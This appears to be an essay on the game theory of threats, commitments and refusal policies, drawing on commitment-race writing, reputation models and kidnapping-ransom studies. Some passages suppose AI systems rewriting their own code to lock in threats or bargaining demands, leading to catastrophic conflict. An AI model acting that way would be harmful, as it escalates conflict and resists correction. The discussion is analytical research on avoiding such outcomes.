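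Alice gains nothing from a commitment if Bob doesn't know about it or suspects that she can undo it. A target can therefore sometimes protect himself by being impossible to reach, but a device that is already running will still harm him.

Alice can bind herself to carry out a threat without binding herself to make it. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail does this, since she predicts the target's answer before she starts her program. A committed threatener has bound herself to make the threat and carry it out before taking the target's policy into account. To tell which kind of threatener Alice is, Bob, her target, needs to know whether she considered his policy before she switched on her device. He cannot learn this by inspecting the device.

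### Solving the game in both orders

Suppose Alice can either bind herself to threaten Bob and carry out the threat, or keep quiet. Bob's policy is either to yield or to refuse. Each cell gives Alice's result first, then Bob's.

| | Bob yields | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice binds herself** | +$1,000, −$1,000 | −$500, −$10,000 |
| **Alice keeps quiet** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Bob fixes his policy first and Alice can see it. She will commit to carrying out her threat if his policy is to yield, and will make no threat if his policy is to refuse. Bob foresees this, so he chooses to refuse and loses nothing.

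If Alice commits herself first and Bob can see it, he has to choose between losing $1,000 and losing $10,000, so he yields. Alice foresees this, so she commits herself and gains $1,000.

If neither can see what the other has done, Alice may commit herself to her threat while Bob adopts a policy of refusal. He then loses $10,000 and she loses $500, which is the worst result for both. This can happen even if both reasoned well. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, stresses that a conflict can be wasteful in hindsight and still have been a reasonable gamble. Alice can expect to gain on average if she thinks more than a third of people like Bob yield.

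*The Commitment Races problem* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) explains that each agent learns about others on its own subjective timeline, and that an agent is "later" if it has learned of the other's commitment by the time it chooses. This order matters more here than the order in clock time. Alice may bind herself years after Bob adopted his policy, but if she never checked whether he had one, he has not moved first in any useful sense. A perfect predictor effectively moves second even though she acts before the target does. Her action depends on the target's choice, which is why functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing her.

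### The symmetry argument

Bob and Alice each have a good reason to commit to a course of action that doesn't depend on what the other does, so that the other has to adapt to it. If Bob gives in whenever Alice has bound herself to carry out her threat, she has a reason to bind herself. Likewise, if Alice gives up her threat whenever Bob has adopted a policy of refusal, he has a reason to adopt one.

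DiGiovanni uses this symmetry against a common proposal for bargaining between advanced AI systems, which is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. The proposal works if the other side chooses its best response to the policy. But someone who adopts the policy deliberately avoids choosing his own best response to the other side, because he does not want to be exploited, so he should not be extremely confident that the other side will be more accommodating than he is.

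This applies to updateless agents too. Two of them can each ignore the other's demand even after hearing it, because each keeps to the policy it would have chosen beforehand. DiGiovanni compares this with a simultaneous game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Whether an agent refuses to swerve depends on how likely it initially thought the other was to swerve, and the two agents may have started with different beliefs. Updatelessness can save an agent from a commitment it made only because it overlooked something, but the agent still has a reason to ignore the other side's demands.

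Agents who can read each other's source code can also make commitments that depend on that code. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, a program can cooperate if the other program is identical and defect otherwise. DiGiovanni points out that such conditional commitments solve problems in which everyone wants to reach the same outcome. A threatener and a target both want to avoid the harm, but the threatener wants the target to give in, while the target wants no threat at all.

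The target of a threat is in a worse position than a driver in Chicken, who gains by daring if the other driver happens to swerve. If Alice happens not to make a threat, Bob gains nothing from a policy of refusing, since a policy of yielding would have lost him nothing either. His policy helps him only if it influences somebody's decision to threaten. Alice's commitment can benefit her even if she makes it knowing nothing about Bob, as long as he turns out to yield.

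In a large population of Alices and Bobs, two patterns can persist. If all the Bobs refuse, an Alice who binds herself loses $500, so none of them do. If all the Alices bind themselves without looking, a Bob loses $10,000 by refusing and only $1,000 by yielding, so every Bob yields. Game theorists call both patterns equilibria, because nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The payoffs do not determine which pattern a population will reach.

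### Reasons to expect refusal to win

Several differences between the two sides might favour the pattern without threats. For example, targets can cooperate. Where everyone yields, a Bob who starts refusing on his own loses $9,000 more than he would by paying and changes nothing. But if more than two-thirds of the Bobs refuse, an Alice who binds herself without looking loses money on average. Every target then benefits, including those who would still have paid. A law against paying ransoms can raise the share who refuse above two-thirds, even when no target would start refusing alone.

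Cooperation still costs money at the start. If the Alices take a while to notice the change, every refusal during that time costs the target an extra $9,000, which he recovers only after nine later threats fail to arrive. Threateners can cooperate too. A gang that carries out its members' threats gives each of them a reputation that would be hard to earn alone. But threateners are also rivals, since a target who has paid one extortionist has less money left for the next.

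Fair demands are also safer than unfair ones. DiGiovanni argues that a wider range of agents will accept them, and that evolution tends to favour a preference for fair treatment. He therefore doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, and he thinks highly capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. But he disagrees with people who treat this as guaranteed, because an AI system with unusual values or beliefs might consider the possible gain from exploiting others worth the risk of conflict.

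In Baumann's example, however, Alice has less to lose than Bob from committing blindly. If both do so and their commitments conflict, he loses twenty times as much as she does. The counterthreat narrows this gap by raising her loss from $500 to $2,500, but it deters her only if she checks for it before committing herself.

The argument that refusal will win is therefore plausible, but its strength depends on the population. It is stronger the more targets can act together and the more threateners lose by carrying out their threats.

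### Commitment races

If committing first is so valuable, both sides have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo considers agents he calls consequentialists, who choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their present options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they care enough about their reputation. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control the others.

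This gives each of them a reason to commit before it has thought enough. Thinking longer would lead to a better commitment, but it might also reveal what somebody else has already committed to. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash Bargaining Solution as bullying. The other sets the limit at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing gains fairly. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

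Both commitments were meant as defences. A rule for refusing unfair demands can therefore cause the conflict it was supposed to prevent, if the parties disagree about which demands are unfair and neither can change its position. This matters especially in the haggling cases, where the policy test does not determine the fair price.

One objection is that damaging fights over threats are fairly rare among people, so they should be rare among other agents too. Kokotajlo replies that people are bad at making binding commitments. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly that would have gone if she could have made any commitment she liked. An AI system might be able to make such commitments by altering its code, and it might worry less about retaliation or reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain, though, that commitment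 races are a big problem.

His account assumes that the later party learns about the earlier commitment and still adapts to it. If the later party never learns of it, or would respond the same way whenever it was made, committing earlier gives no advantage.

Yudkowsky's answer relies on the second possibility. He holds that commitment races occur only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. Suppose an opponent in the Ultimatum Game demands $6 of the $10 when $5 would be fair. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The opponent would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so committing himself earlier would not help him.

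The same method works for Bob. No demand is fair here, so he should yield just rarely enough to make threatening him unprofitable, which means slightly less often than the threshold of c/(D + c), or one third. This deters every Alice who knows his policy, and an Alice who threatens him anyway costs him about $7,000 on average, instead of the $10,000 he would lose under strict refusal. This policy is better than always yielding as long as fewer than about 14% of threats are unresponsive, while for strict refusal the limit is 10%.

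In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer risks so much that the target can pay nearly 99.9% of the time and still make the blackmail unprofitable. If the blackmailer starts the program anyway, the target loses about $2,000 on average instead of $1,000,000. The method helps less when the blackmailer has less to lose by carrying out the threat, because the target then has to refuse more often.

Bob has to know what Alice stands to gain and lose, though not when she committed herself. She, or whoever set up her commitment, also has to take his odds into account. If neither does, she will keep threatening him, and he will suffer the full harm roughly two times in three. DiGiovanni finds this gap in such answers, which need either nearly everyone to adopt the same policy or the other side to respond sensibly to it. He doubts the former because agents who accept the same decision theory may still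 model the situation differently, notice different evidence or approximate the theory in different ways.

Yudkowsky has also proposed a way to limit the damage when two honest parties disagree about what is fair. Each party starts with the outcome it considers fair, say 100 points for itself and 100 for the other. If the other disagrees, the first party becomes willing to accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98, and so on. The two meet at an outcome that is somewhat wasteful but better than a fight. Neither gains by exaggerating its idea of fairness, because every concession one party makes also leaves the other worse off.

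DiGiovanni objects that an aggressive party may refuse to take part in the procedure. He imagines an AI system, Clippy, which is confident that its opponent, Friendly, will back down if Clippy stays out. If Clippy joins, Friendly no longer risks a damaging fight and may demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy joins, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out.

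*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) denies that agents need to hurry to commit. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) An agent only has to commit before it simulates the other party closely enough to learn what that party has committed to. Until then, it can think for as long as it likes. The other party can do the same, so each has to choose a demand that will probably be compatible with one it hasn't seen.

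The post illustrates this with two parties dividing a pie. Each commits to a share and to a punishment. Each first destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand left over, then destroys another half a percentage point for every point by which it ends up short of its own demand. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%. If both demand d percent, where d is between 50 and about 67, each ends up with 200 − 3d percent. Demands of 55% leave them with 35% each, and demands of 60% leave them with 20% each. Both lose little when their demands overlap slightly, but the method needs both sides to guess well.

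The additional punishment is meant to deter greed. Without it, someone could demand 70% at no risk. He would get the full 70% from a party who asked for only 30%, and he would still get 49% from a party who asked for 51%, which is what a modest demand would have brought him.

All this assumes that agents can avoid imagining each other accurately until they have committed themselves, and can read each other's commitments afterwards. The day after publishing the post, its author became less certain of the first assumption and put the chance that the solution works at 75%. A few days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception and yield to anyone who became immovable before learning of the exception. This avoids some fights and gives no one who knows about the exception a reason to become immovable. But an agent that doesn't know about it can still benefit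 from becoming immovable, so the race may return.

The exception closely resembles the selective rule, with the added drawback that people may try to commit themselves to qualify for it. A commenter under the 2025 post suggests refusing even someone who has committed himself irrevocably, because the refusal punishes his earlier decision to do so. That can deter him only if he had some idea, when he made the decision, of how others would respond.

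### What a small chance of commitment can do

So far Bob has known whether Alice is committed, but economists have also studied what happens when he only thinks she might be. They started from a puzzle Reinhard Selten published in 1978, in which a chain store faces a series of local competitors. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than tolerating one, so it won't fight the last competitor. It therefore has no reason to protect its reputation by fighting the second-to-last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier competitor. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that this reasoning can fail if competitors think there is even a small chance that the store always fights.

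The same thing can happen with threats. Suppose Alice threatens twenty targets in turn, with the same stakes as before, and each target can see how the earlier encounters went. There is a 2% chance that she is committed to pressing her button after every refusal. Otherwise she is an ordinary threatener who cares only about money and can back down.

- **The last target refuses.** An ordinary Alice has nobody left to impress, so only a committed one would press. Refusing costs the target 2% of $10,000, or $200 on average, and yielding costs $1,000. He would need to put the chance that she is committed above 10% before he paid.
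- **The nineteenth target pays.** If he refused and an ordinary Alice backed down, the last target would know that she was bluffing. She therefore sometimes presses, just often enough that the last target, having seen it, thinks there is a 10% chance that she is committed. This requires a 20% chance of pressing overall, 2% from the committed Alice and 18% from the ordinary one. The last target is then indifferent and pays half the time, which brings Alice $500 on average, exactly what pressing cost her. But a 20% chance of losing $10,000 is worse than losing $1,000, so the nineteenth target pays and none of this happens.
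- **The first eighteen pay too.** If one of them refused, even an ordinary Alice would certainly press, because the next target would go on paying her as long as she had not been caught bluffing.

Alice collects $19,000, although each of these targets would have refused her if he had been the only one. In 98 cases out of 100, the money goes to a threatener who was never committed. In general, a target with n encounters left, including his own, pays if the chance that Alice is committed is greater than (D/H)ⁿ. With these stakes, the threshold is 10% for the last target, 1% for the one before him and 0.1% for the one before that.

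The result assumes that targets can see what happened to the others and that everyone works out the consequences correctly. It also assumes that only the threatener might be committed, but a target can try to build a reputation too. If one Bob faces many Alices in turn, and each thinks he might be someone who never yields, he may refuse early threats to prevent later ones.

This is much more expensive for him. Each refusal that Alice punishes costs him $9,000 more than paying, so it has to prevent nine later threats to make up for the loss. Alice spends $500 to carry out a threat, and one later payment covers that twice. Refusing in order to prevent later threats may be worthwhile for a government that expects decades of hostage taking, but not for a family that will face at most one kidnapping.

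In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul studied bargaining in which both sides might be committed. Two parties negotiate over how to divide something, and both lose from delay. Each has a small chance of being obstinate, meaning that it will never accept less than it has demanded. An ordinary bargainer can pretend to be obstinate and hope that the other gives in. The longer both hold out, the more likely each seems to be obstinate.

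Suppose two equally patient parties are dividing $10 and each demands $6. One has a 1% chance of being obstinate and the other a 0.1% chance. In equilibrium, if neither gives in, both must become certain at the same moment that the other is obstinate. The party with the weaker reputation starts further from that point, so it gives in immediately with a probability of 90%. If it does not, the other party raises its estimate of the chance that its opponent is obstinate from 0.1% to 1%, and the two continue on equal terms.

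Greedier demands make a reputation for not backing down slower to build. Someone who demands $9 out of $10 leaves the other party only $1 for giving in, so that party loses little by waiting. If the demand is $6, the other party would get $4 and loses more by waiting. Ransom negotiations that drag on and harm both sides resemble this model more closely than Alice's button does. A kidnapper who wants others to believe quickly that he won't back down may therefore do better with a modest demand.

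## Threateners who do not mind the cost of carrying out the threat

A refusal policy deters Alice only because carrying out a refused threat costs her something. Pressing her button costs $500, so threatening Bob is worthwhile only if the chance that he yields is above c/(D + c), or one in three. If pressing cost $50, the chance would only have to be above 50/1,050, or one in twenty-one. If it cost $5, the threshold would be about one in two hundred, and if it cost nothing, any chance above zero would be enough.

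This matters because few refusal policies are perfectly reliable. If one Bob in ten gives in, an Alice who risks $500 loses $350 per threat on average, while an Alice who risks $50 makes $55. Yudkowsky's method of yielding just rarely enough to make threats unprofitable is also less useful when Alice risks less. If she risks only $50, Bob must yield less than 5% of the time, so an Alice who threatens him anyway costs him about $9,570 on average, hardly less than under strict refusal.

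Alice may also have to spend money before she hears Bob's answer, for instance on building the button. Call this her preparation cost, s. She pays it whether Bob yields or refuses, so a threat is worth making only if

**p > (c + s) / (D + c).**

If pressing is free but preparing costs $200, she needs a 20% chance that Bob yields. So a target who cannot make the harm more expensive to carry out may still be able to deter threats by making them more expensive to prepare. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions the option of punishing the threat itself, even if the threatener never carries it out.

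If both costs are exactly zero and Bob is certain to refuse, Alice gets nothing whether she threatens him or not. Her payoffs give her no reason to do either, so her choice depends on something else, such as a grudge or the hope that Bob will give in. That hope is reason enough to threaten him, since she would gain even if he paid only one time in a thousand. In practice, a target should expect costless threats to continue under any refusal policy that people occasionally break.

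A negative cost means that Alice gains from carrying out the threat. Suppose pressing the button gives her satisfaction worth $200. If she has no preparation cost, she will threaten Bob whatever his policy is. She would prefer his $1,000, but she gains even if he refuses. But if she first has to spend $400 on the button, a refusal leaves her $200 worse off than if she had made no threat. To break even, she needs a 25% chance that he will pay. Refusal can therefore deter even someone who enjoys the harm, as long as preparing it costs more than the enjoyment is worth.

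### Where low costs come from

Automation lowers c when the harm takes little effort, as when a program deletes a stranger's files. It does not always do so, since the program in Mechanical Blackmail runs by itself but running it still costs the blackmailer $1,000,000. Automation can also spread the preparation cost over many targets. A program that costs $10,000 to write and reaches 10,000 people costs $1 per threat.

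Alice can gain more from a reputation for following through than she loses by pressing the button. In Selten's chain store puzzle, for example, a chain faces twenty competitors. Against each one, it earns 5 if the competitor stays out, 2 if the competitor opens and the chain tolerates it, and nothing if the chain starts a price war. A price war therefore costs the chain 2, but each later competitor it scares away is worth 3. Selten accepted the argument that the chain should never fight, but said that in its place he would fight until near the end.

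Let R be the value of the later payments Alice gains by carrying out the threat after a refusal. Her net cost is then c − R. If R is $450, carrying out the threat costs her only $50. If R is $600, she gains $100 by carrying it out, so Bob alone can't deter her.

But R consists entirely of other people's payments. If the later targets also refused, Alice would again lose $500. Bob's own policy doesn't affect her threat, so only a rule of refusal that most targets follow can deter her.

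Baumann points out that members of the mafia may win respect by carrying out threats, and children may gain status by bullying, but that a reputation for threatening people also makes others less willing to cooperate. He expects the overall effect to be bad for the threatener in most cases, though he is far from certain.

Alice is harder for targets to deal with when she carries out threats for an audience that has no reason to fear her. If she wants to impress recruits or appear on television, she gains from carrying out a threat even if every target refuses.

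Anger can make someone carry out a threat at a loss. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) model this in *Credible Threats* with a game over $20. The first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or she can grab. If she grabs, he can accept $3 and leave her $17, or punish her so that both get nothing. Punishing costs him $3, so he would never do it if he cared only about money.

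In the model, his frustration is the gap between the money he expected and the most he can still get. His utility is

**own money − θ × frustration × the other player's money,**

where θ measures how much he wants to vent his frustration on her. If he expected her to share, a grab reduces the most he can get from $13 to $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − 170θ to him and punishing is worth zero. He punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he expected the grab, he is not frustrated and takes the $3.

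This gives a spoken threat some force even though it isn't binding. If the second player says he will punish a grab and thinks the first player believes him, he expects her to share. If she grabbed anyway, he would be angry enough to punish her. To test the model, Dufwenberg and colleagues let some second players send messages before the first players chose, and asked participants what they expected to happen. Threats changed those expectations, made costly punishment more common, and deterred first players from exploiting their position.

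In the same model, suppose Alice expects $1,000 and Bob refuses. To carry out her threat, she has to spend $500 to destroy $10,000 of his money. She will do it if she is angry enough to spend more than five cents for each dollar he loses. If she had expected a refusal, she would not be frustrated and would drop the threat. On this account, refusal is most dangerous when it is unexpected, and a well-known refusal policy prevents some of the anger as well as some of the threats. Extortionists may not feel the same anger as the players in the experiment, who had a reasonable claim to a share of the money.

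### A threat or only an announcement?

By the payoff test, someone who loses nothing by carrying out a threat is only announcing what he will do, like a landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying. But the test can miss a threat that refusal would deter, as it does with the robber who would kill a witness. Once Alice has spent $400 on a button she enjoys pressing, she loses nothing by pressing it after Bob refuses. But she would have been $200 better off never threatening him, so she would not have done it if she had known he would refuse. Refusal gives a threatener no reason to stop if she is better off making a threat that is refused than making no threat.

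The table applies three of the tests to Alice when Bob's policy is to always refuse. "Yes" means her demand counts as a threat the rule should refuse. Her payoffs include her enjoyment, her anger and any later income. She has no preparation cost unless the table lists one.

| Alice's situation | Payoff | Policy | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing costs $50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pressing costs nothing | No | Depends on the tie-breaker | Depends on the tie-breaker |
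| She enjoys pressing, worth $200 | No | No | No |
| She enjoys it, but preparing cost $400 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pressing costs $500, but an unexpected refusal would enrage her | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pressing costs $500 and earns $600 from later targets | No | No | No |

Even when the policy test shows that a threat is unresponsive, the selective rule has Bob pay only if he would lose less by paying than by refusing. That depends on whether paying would stop Alice from pressing. If pressing loses her $500, she has no reason to do it once she has been paid, but if she enjoys it, she can take the $1,000 and press anyway. Her enjoyment is the reason a refusal doesn't deter her, and it also makes her promise to spare him hard to believe.

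She will keep that promise only if breaking it would cost her more than $200. If she relies on future payments, she has a reason to keep it, because nobody will pay her once people learn that she harms those who do. Bob can therefore deal with her more safely than with a personal enemy he will never meet again. In general, if the harm would be just as large after payment, Bob loses less by yielding only when it lowers the chance of harm by more than D/H.

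### Kidnappers who gain even when governments refuse

Much of the evidence about refusal policies comes from kidnapping. One condition in Lapan and Sandler's model is that terrorists gain only from concessions, which excludes terrorists who gain from carrying out a threat. Jenkins (2018) reviewed the evidence for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* He had studied hostage taking since the early 1970s and had advised on kidnapping cases, including some where private parties paid ransoms.

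According to Jenkins, kidnappers may not know US policy, may not believe it or may not care about it. He thinks indifference is the most important reason. Holding a hostage can bring a group publicity, standing among its rivals and protection from bombing, and killing one can attract recruits. Some groups make demands they know the government will reject, so that they can murder the hostage and blame the government.

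*Four Myths About Ransoms*, a 2015 opinion piece in favour of paying, describes ransom as a "Plan B" for most terrorist groups, which take hostages mainly for intimidation and propaganda. Islamic State held 17 hostages in Syria and made no ransom demands until at least November 2013, many months after the first captures. The delay suggests that money was not its only motive, though a group can also wait because it expects a larger ransom later.

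However, not all the kidnappers whom Jenkins calls indifferent gain from a refusal. In a database of 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, unknown perpetrators carried out 118, and most of these appear to have been criminal gangs that wanted cash. They did not care whether the money came from the US government or the victim's family. Other kidnappers made their demands on foreign governments. They may well have needed a concession, but they did not expect it from the US government. Neither group's behaviour is much evidence of what would happen if everyone who could pay refused.

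Brazil's government released 15 prisoners in exchange for the US ambassador in September 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas seized that December. Argentina's government refused concessions but companies paid, so guerrillas began to kidnap executives instead of officials, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's government also refused, but kidnappings continued there, many of them for publicity and with no demand.

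The kidnappers in Brazil and Argentina behaved as though concessions mattered to them, but many in Uruguay did not need them. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the suppression of the groups, often by brutal methods, rather than to policies on concessions.

### Does refusing concessions reduce kidnapping?

The simplest comparison, by nationality, gives little support to a policy of refusal. The United States and Britain have the clearest policies against concessions, yet the database records more kidnappings of Americans (356) and Britons (149) than of French (143) or German (108) citizens. Jenkins warns that this may only reflect how many people from each country live or travel in dangerous places. The American total is also only about eight cases a year, which makes a policy's effect hard to detect.

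*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) looks instead at what happened after terrorists won concessions. It compares three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms, including France, Germany and Canada. Its statistical model treats the number of kidnappings in a period as varying randomly around an underlying rate, which can jump at dates the model estimates from the data. The paper estimates how much terrorists' earlier negotiation successes raised that rate.

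They found that such successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013. *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) had also found that past concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings.

Kidnappers sometimes won concessions even when they took citizens of countries with firm policies. Jenkins reports from the 2016 study that somebody made concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans in 2001–2013, down from 23.1% in 1978–2000. For the ten paying countries, the 2001–2013 figure was 23.8%. If kidnappers expected success at those rates and had no preparation costs, the threshold formula would imply that abducting Americans was worthwhile whenever the kidnappers' loss from a refusal was less than about 12% of what they demanded. For citizens of the paying countries, the limit would be about 31%.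 Firmer refusal should therefore discourage some kidnappers who need concessions, but not those who lose very little when refused.

Two other studies give reason to doubt that refusing to pay ransoms protects a country's own citizens from kidnapping. In 2015 Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, found little sign that jihadist groups choose hostages by nationality. The groups often seem to seize whoever is available. In 2017 Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman, at the research organisation New America, examined 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016. They found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage.

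These findings may be more compatible than they look. If kidnappers seize any foreigner they can find, one country's payments may encourage kidnapping in general, and another country's refusals may protect everybody a little. Comparing nationalities would then miss much of the effect. But Brandt and colleagues also claim that refusal protected American and British citizens in particular, which is harder to reconcile with opportunistic kidnapping. If a group expands into an area with many French residents, French hostages and French ransoms could both increase without one causing the other. As Jenkins says, the studies need closer comparison before anyone can settle the matter.

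All sides accept that many kidnappings would continue under a policy of refusal. Brandt and colleagues themselves expect terrorists to keep seizing Americans and Britons because of their grievances and the media attention. Their largest estimate implies that about 100 kidnappings would happen without concessions for every 187 that happen with them. If 187 were the number under a policy of yielding and 100 the number under a policy of refusal, the unresponsive share u would be about 53%. Refusal would then do less harm overall only if a concession did more than half as much harm as it averted. This is a rough calculation, since the paying countries did not concede in every case, and consistent concessions might attract many more kidnappers.

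### What refusal does to the hostages

The policy seems to affect what happens to hostages more clearly than who gets kidnapped. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages, compared with 12% of other Western hostages. According to Mellon and colleagues, eight in ten hostages from the European Union came home from jihadist captivity, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons.

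Some of this difference probably comes from hostility, since jihadist groups had reasons to kill Americans besides the U.S. government's refusal to pay, and the figures cover the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Still, the high release rates suggest payment often works even with groups that gain from killing. A group that holds hostages from several countries can ransom some and kill others, and the killings may frighten the remaining governments or families into paying. Such a group has a reason to release the hostages it has been paid for.

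Fewer kidnappings can therefore come with more deaths. If 12% of 187 hostages died under concessions, about 22 people would die, compared with 47 if 47% of 100 hostages died under refusal. This comparison combines figures from different studies and does not adjust for hostility towards Americans, so it cannot show that refusal leads to more deaths overall. It also leaves out what terrorists do with the ransom money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47 rifles it would buy. A government should count the later attacks that ransoms fund as part of D, the cost of yielding, even though the hostage's family may not.

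Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. Americans at home routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, yet such kidnappings are uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers and courts punish them severely. In the threat game, policing raises the preparation cost s, which a kidnapper risks whether or not anyone pays him. The risk of prison can therefore deter someone who enjoys the harm or wants publicity, as long as prison outweighs the gain for him.

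The risk of death or capture is less of a deterrent to people who accept it as part of the plan. Brandt and colleagues found that terrorist casualties generally did not reduce kidnappings, because religious fundamentalists had come to dominate terrorism. Physical protection can still stop such people from reaching a particular target, though they may choose another. Sandler and Arce report that terrorists immediately turned from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping after the United States introduced metal detectors at airports in January 1973.

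## Threateners who are mistaken about the target

The best-known example of a threatener who misjudges his target comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who are *transparent*, meaning that neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb that could blow up the island. He has become a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even when this is worse for him, and he uses the bomb to force the other man to work as his slave. The slave frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, who ignores all threats whatever the consequences. The man with the bomb can see this, so he has nothing to gain from another threat.

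Then he has a lapse of memory. He wants a coconut the other man has just picked, and repeats his usual threat. The threat-ignorer refuses, knowing what will happen, and the bomb kills them both.

Parfit described a threatener whom refusal fails to deter only because he has forgotten that his target ignores threats. The threatener has no prior commitment to threaten, and carrying out the threat would cost him his life. Parfit concluded that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore this threat, since refusing was disastrous for the target and did nobody any good. He returned to the example in 2001 in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, where he called it Your Fatal Threat.

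### Is it rational to act on a useful disposition?

Parfit was arguing against David Gauthier, a philosopher who held that if a disposition makes someone's life go better, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier mainly wanted to defend keeping promises. People avoid making profitable agreements with anyone they expect to cheat, so if they can read one another's intentions well enough, trustworthy people do better than purely self-interested ones. Gauthier inferred that a trustworthy person acts rationally even when keeping a promise makes her worse off. By the same reasoning, it is rational for the threat-ignorer to refuse the coconut, and Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, writing "We are unmoved".

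He later added the condition that acting on a disposition is rational only while one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life better. The fatal threat removes that reason, so the threat-ignorer may hand over the coconut.

Parfit answered with a changed version of the story, in which the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. The disposition has therefore made his life better even if acting on it now gets him killed, so by Gauthier's condition he should refuse. But in this version a rescue party has also just landed, and the man will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Parfit sees no reason for him to die for a disposition merely because it was useful in the past.

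Gauthier could instead have required the disposition to be useful at the time of acting. The threat-ignorer could then give in, but Gauthier would lose his defence of promises, because trustworthiness helps people when they make an agreement but is often a burden when they have to keep it.

Parfit also objects that useful dispositions can produce crazy acts. In his example, Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, knows that threats will no longer work, and prepares to leave. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. His insanity protects him, but burning the manuscripts achieves nothing because the robber is already convinced. Gauthier's view implies that burning them is rational because it results from a useful disposition,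 which Parfit finds very hard to believe. He regards refusing the fatal threat in the same way, as an unwelcome side effect of a state worth getting into.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) presented a different theory, which Parfit's paper does not discuss. It compares a person's life with how it would have gone if she had never committed herself. Suppose a farmer promises to help with her neighbour's harvest if he helps with hers first. Once he has done so, returning the help only makes her worse off, but she is still better off than if she had promised nothing and harvested alone. Keeping the promise is therefore rational on this theory.

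Carrying out a failed threat is usually not rational. Suppose two farmers maintain a lane together, and one threatens to let it decay if her neighbour stops contributing. If he stops anyway and she carries out her threat, she loses the lane. She would have been better off making no threat and maintaining it alone. Gauthier had defended nuclear retaliation on the grounds that it could be rational to intend it, but he later withdrew that defence.

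A threat can still be rational as part of a policy. A firm that always retaliates against price cuts may lose money on one occasion and yet be better off than it would be without the policy. But Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would harm the threatener more if carried out than the entire policy could be expected to help.

He mentions only briefly that the rational response to a threatener may be a policy of resistance, but his test is easy to apply to Bob. Suppose Bob's refusal policy has deterred everyone except one mistaken Alice. Without the policy, he would have received n threats, including hers, and paid $1,000 each time, whereas refusing Alice loses him $10,000. Leaving aside future threats, the policy has left him better off only if n is greater than H/D, which is ten here. This is the D/H inequality applied to the threats in one person's life.

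Under the test, the man on the island with the rescue party should usually give up the coconut. If he had never become a threat-ignorer, he would have been a slave until the rescuers came and then gone free, which is better than dying. But if he would have died long ago without becoming a threat-ignorer, dying now is still better, and under the test he should refuse. Parfit's altered story therefore remains a problem for Gauthier's later theory.

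MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, points out the odd result that people who badly want to prevent a massive harm cannot rationally threaten to retaliate, because they are so averse to the harm that retaliation would add. Something similar seems to follow for targets. Under Gauthier's theory, if refusing would ruin Bob, he should give in when the time comes, so he cannot sincerely adopt a policy of refusing. Threateners would then do best by threatening the greatest harm.

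MacIntosh proposes that a rational person should first make herself want to keep the commitment. This resembles Schwarz's idea of building agents who are too proud to submit. A proud threat-ignorer can refuse to hand over the coconut without acting against his own values, but he still dies.

### One dollar against ruin

Schwarz's example of paying a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin also involves a mistaken threatener. The blackmailer almost always predicts correctly how people will react, but he can occasionally be wrong and threaten someone who follows functional decision theory (FDT). She refuses to pay and is ruined.

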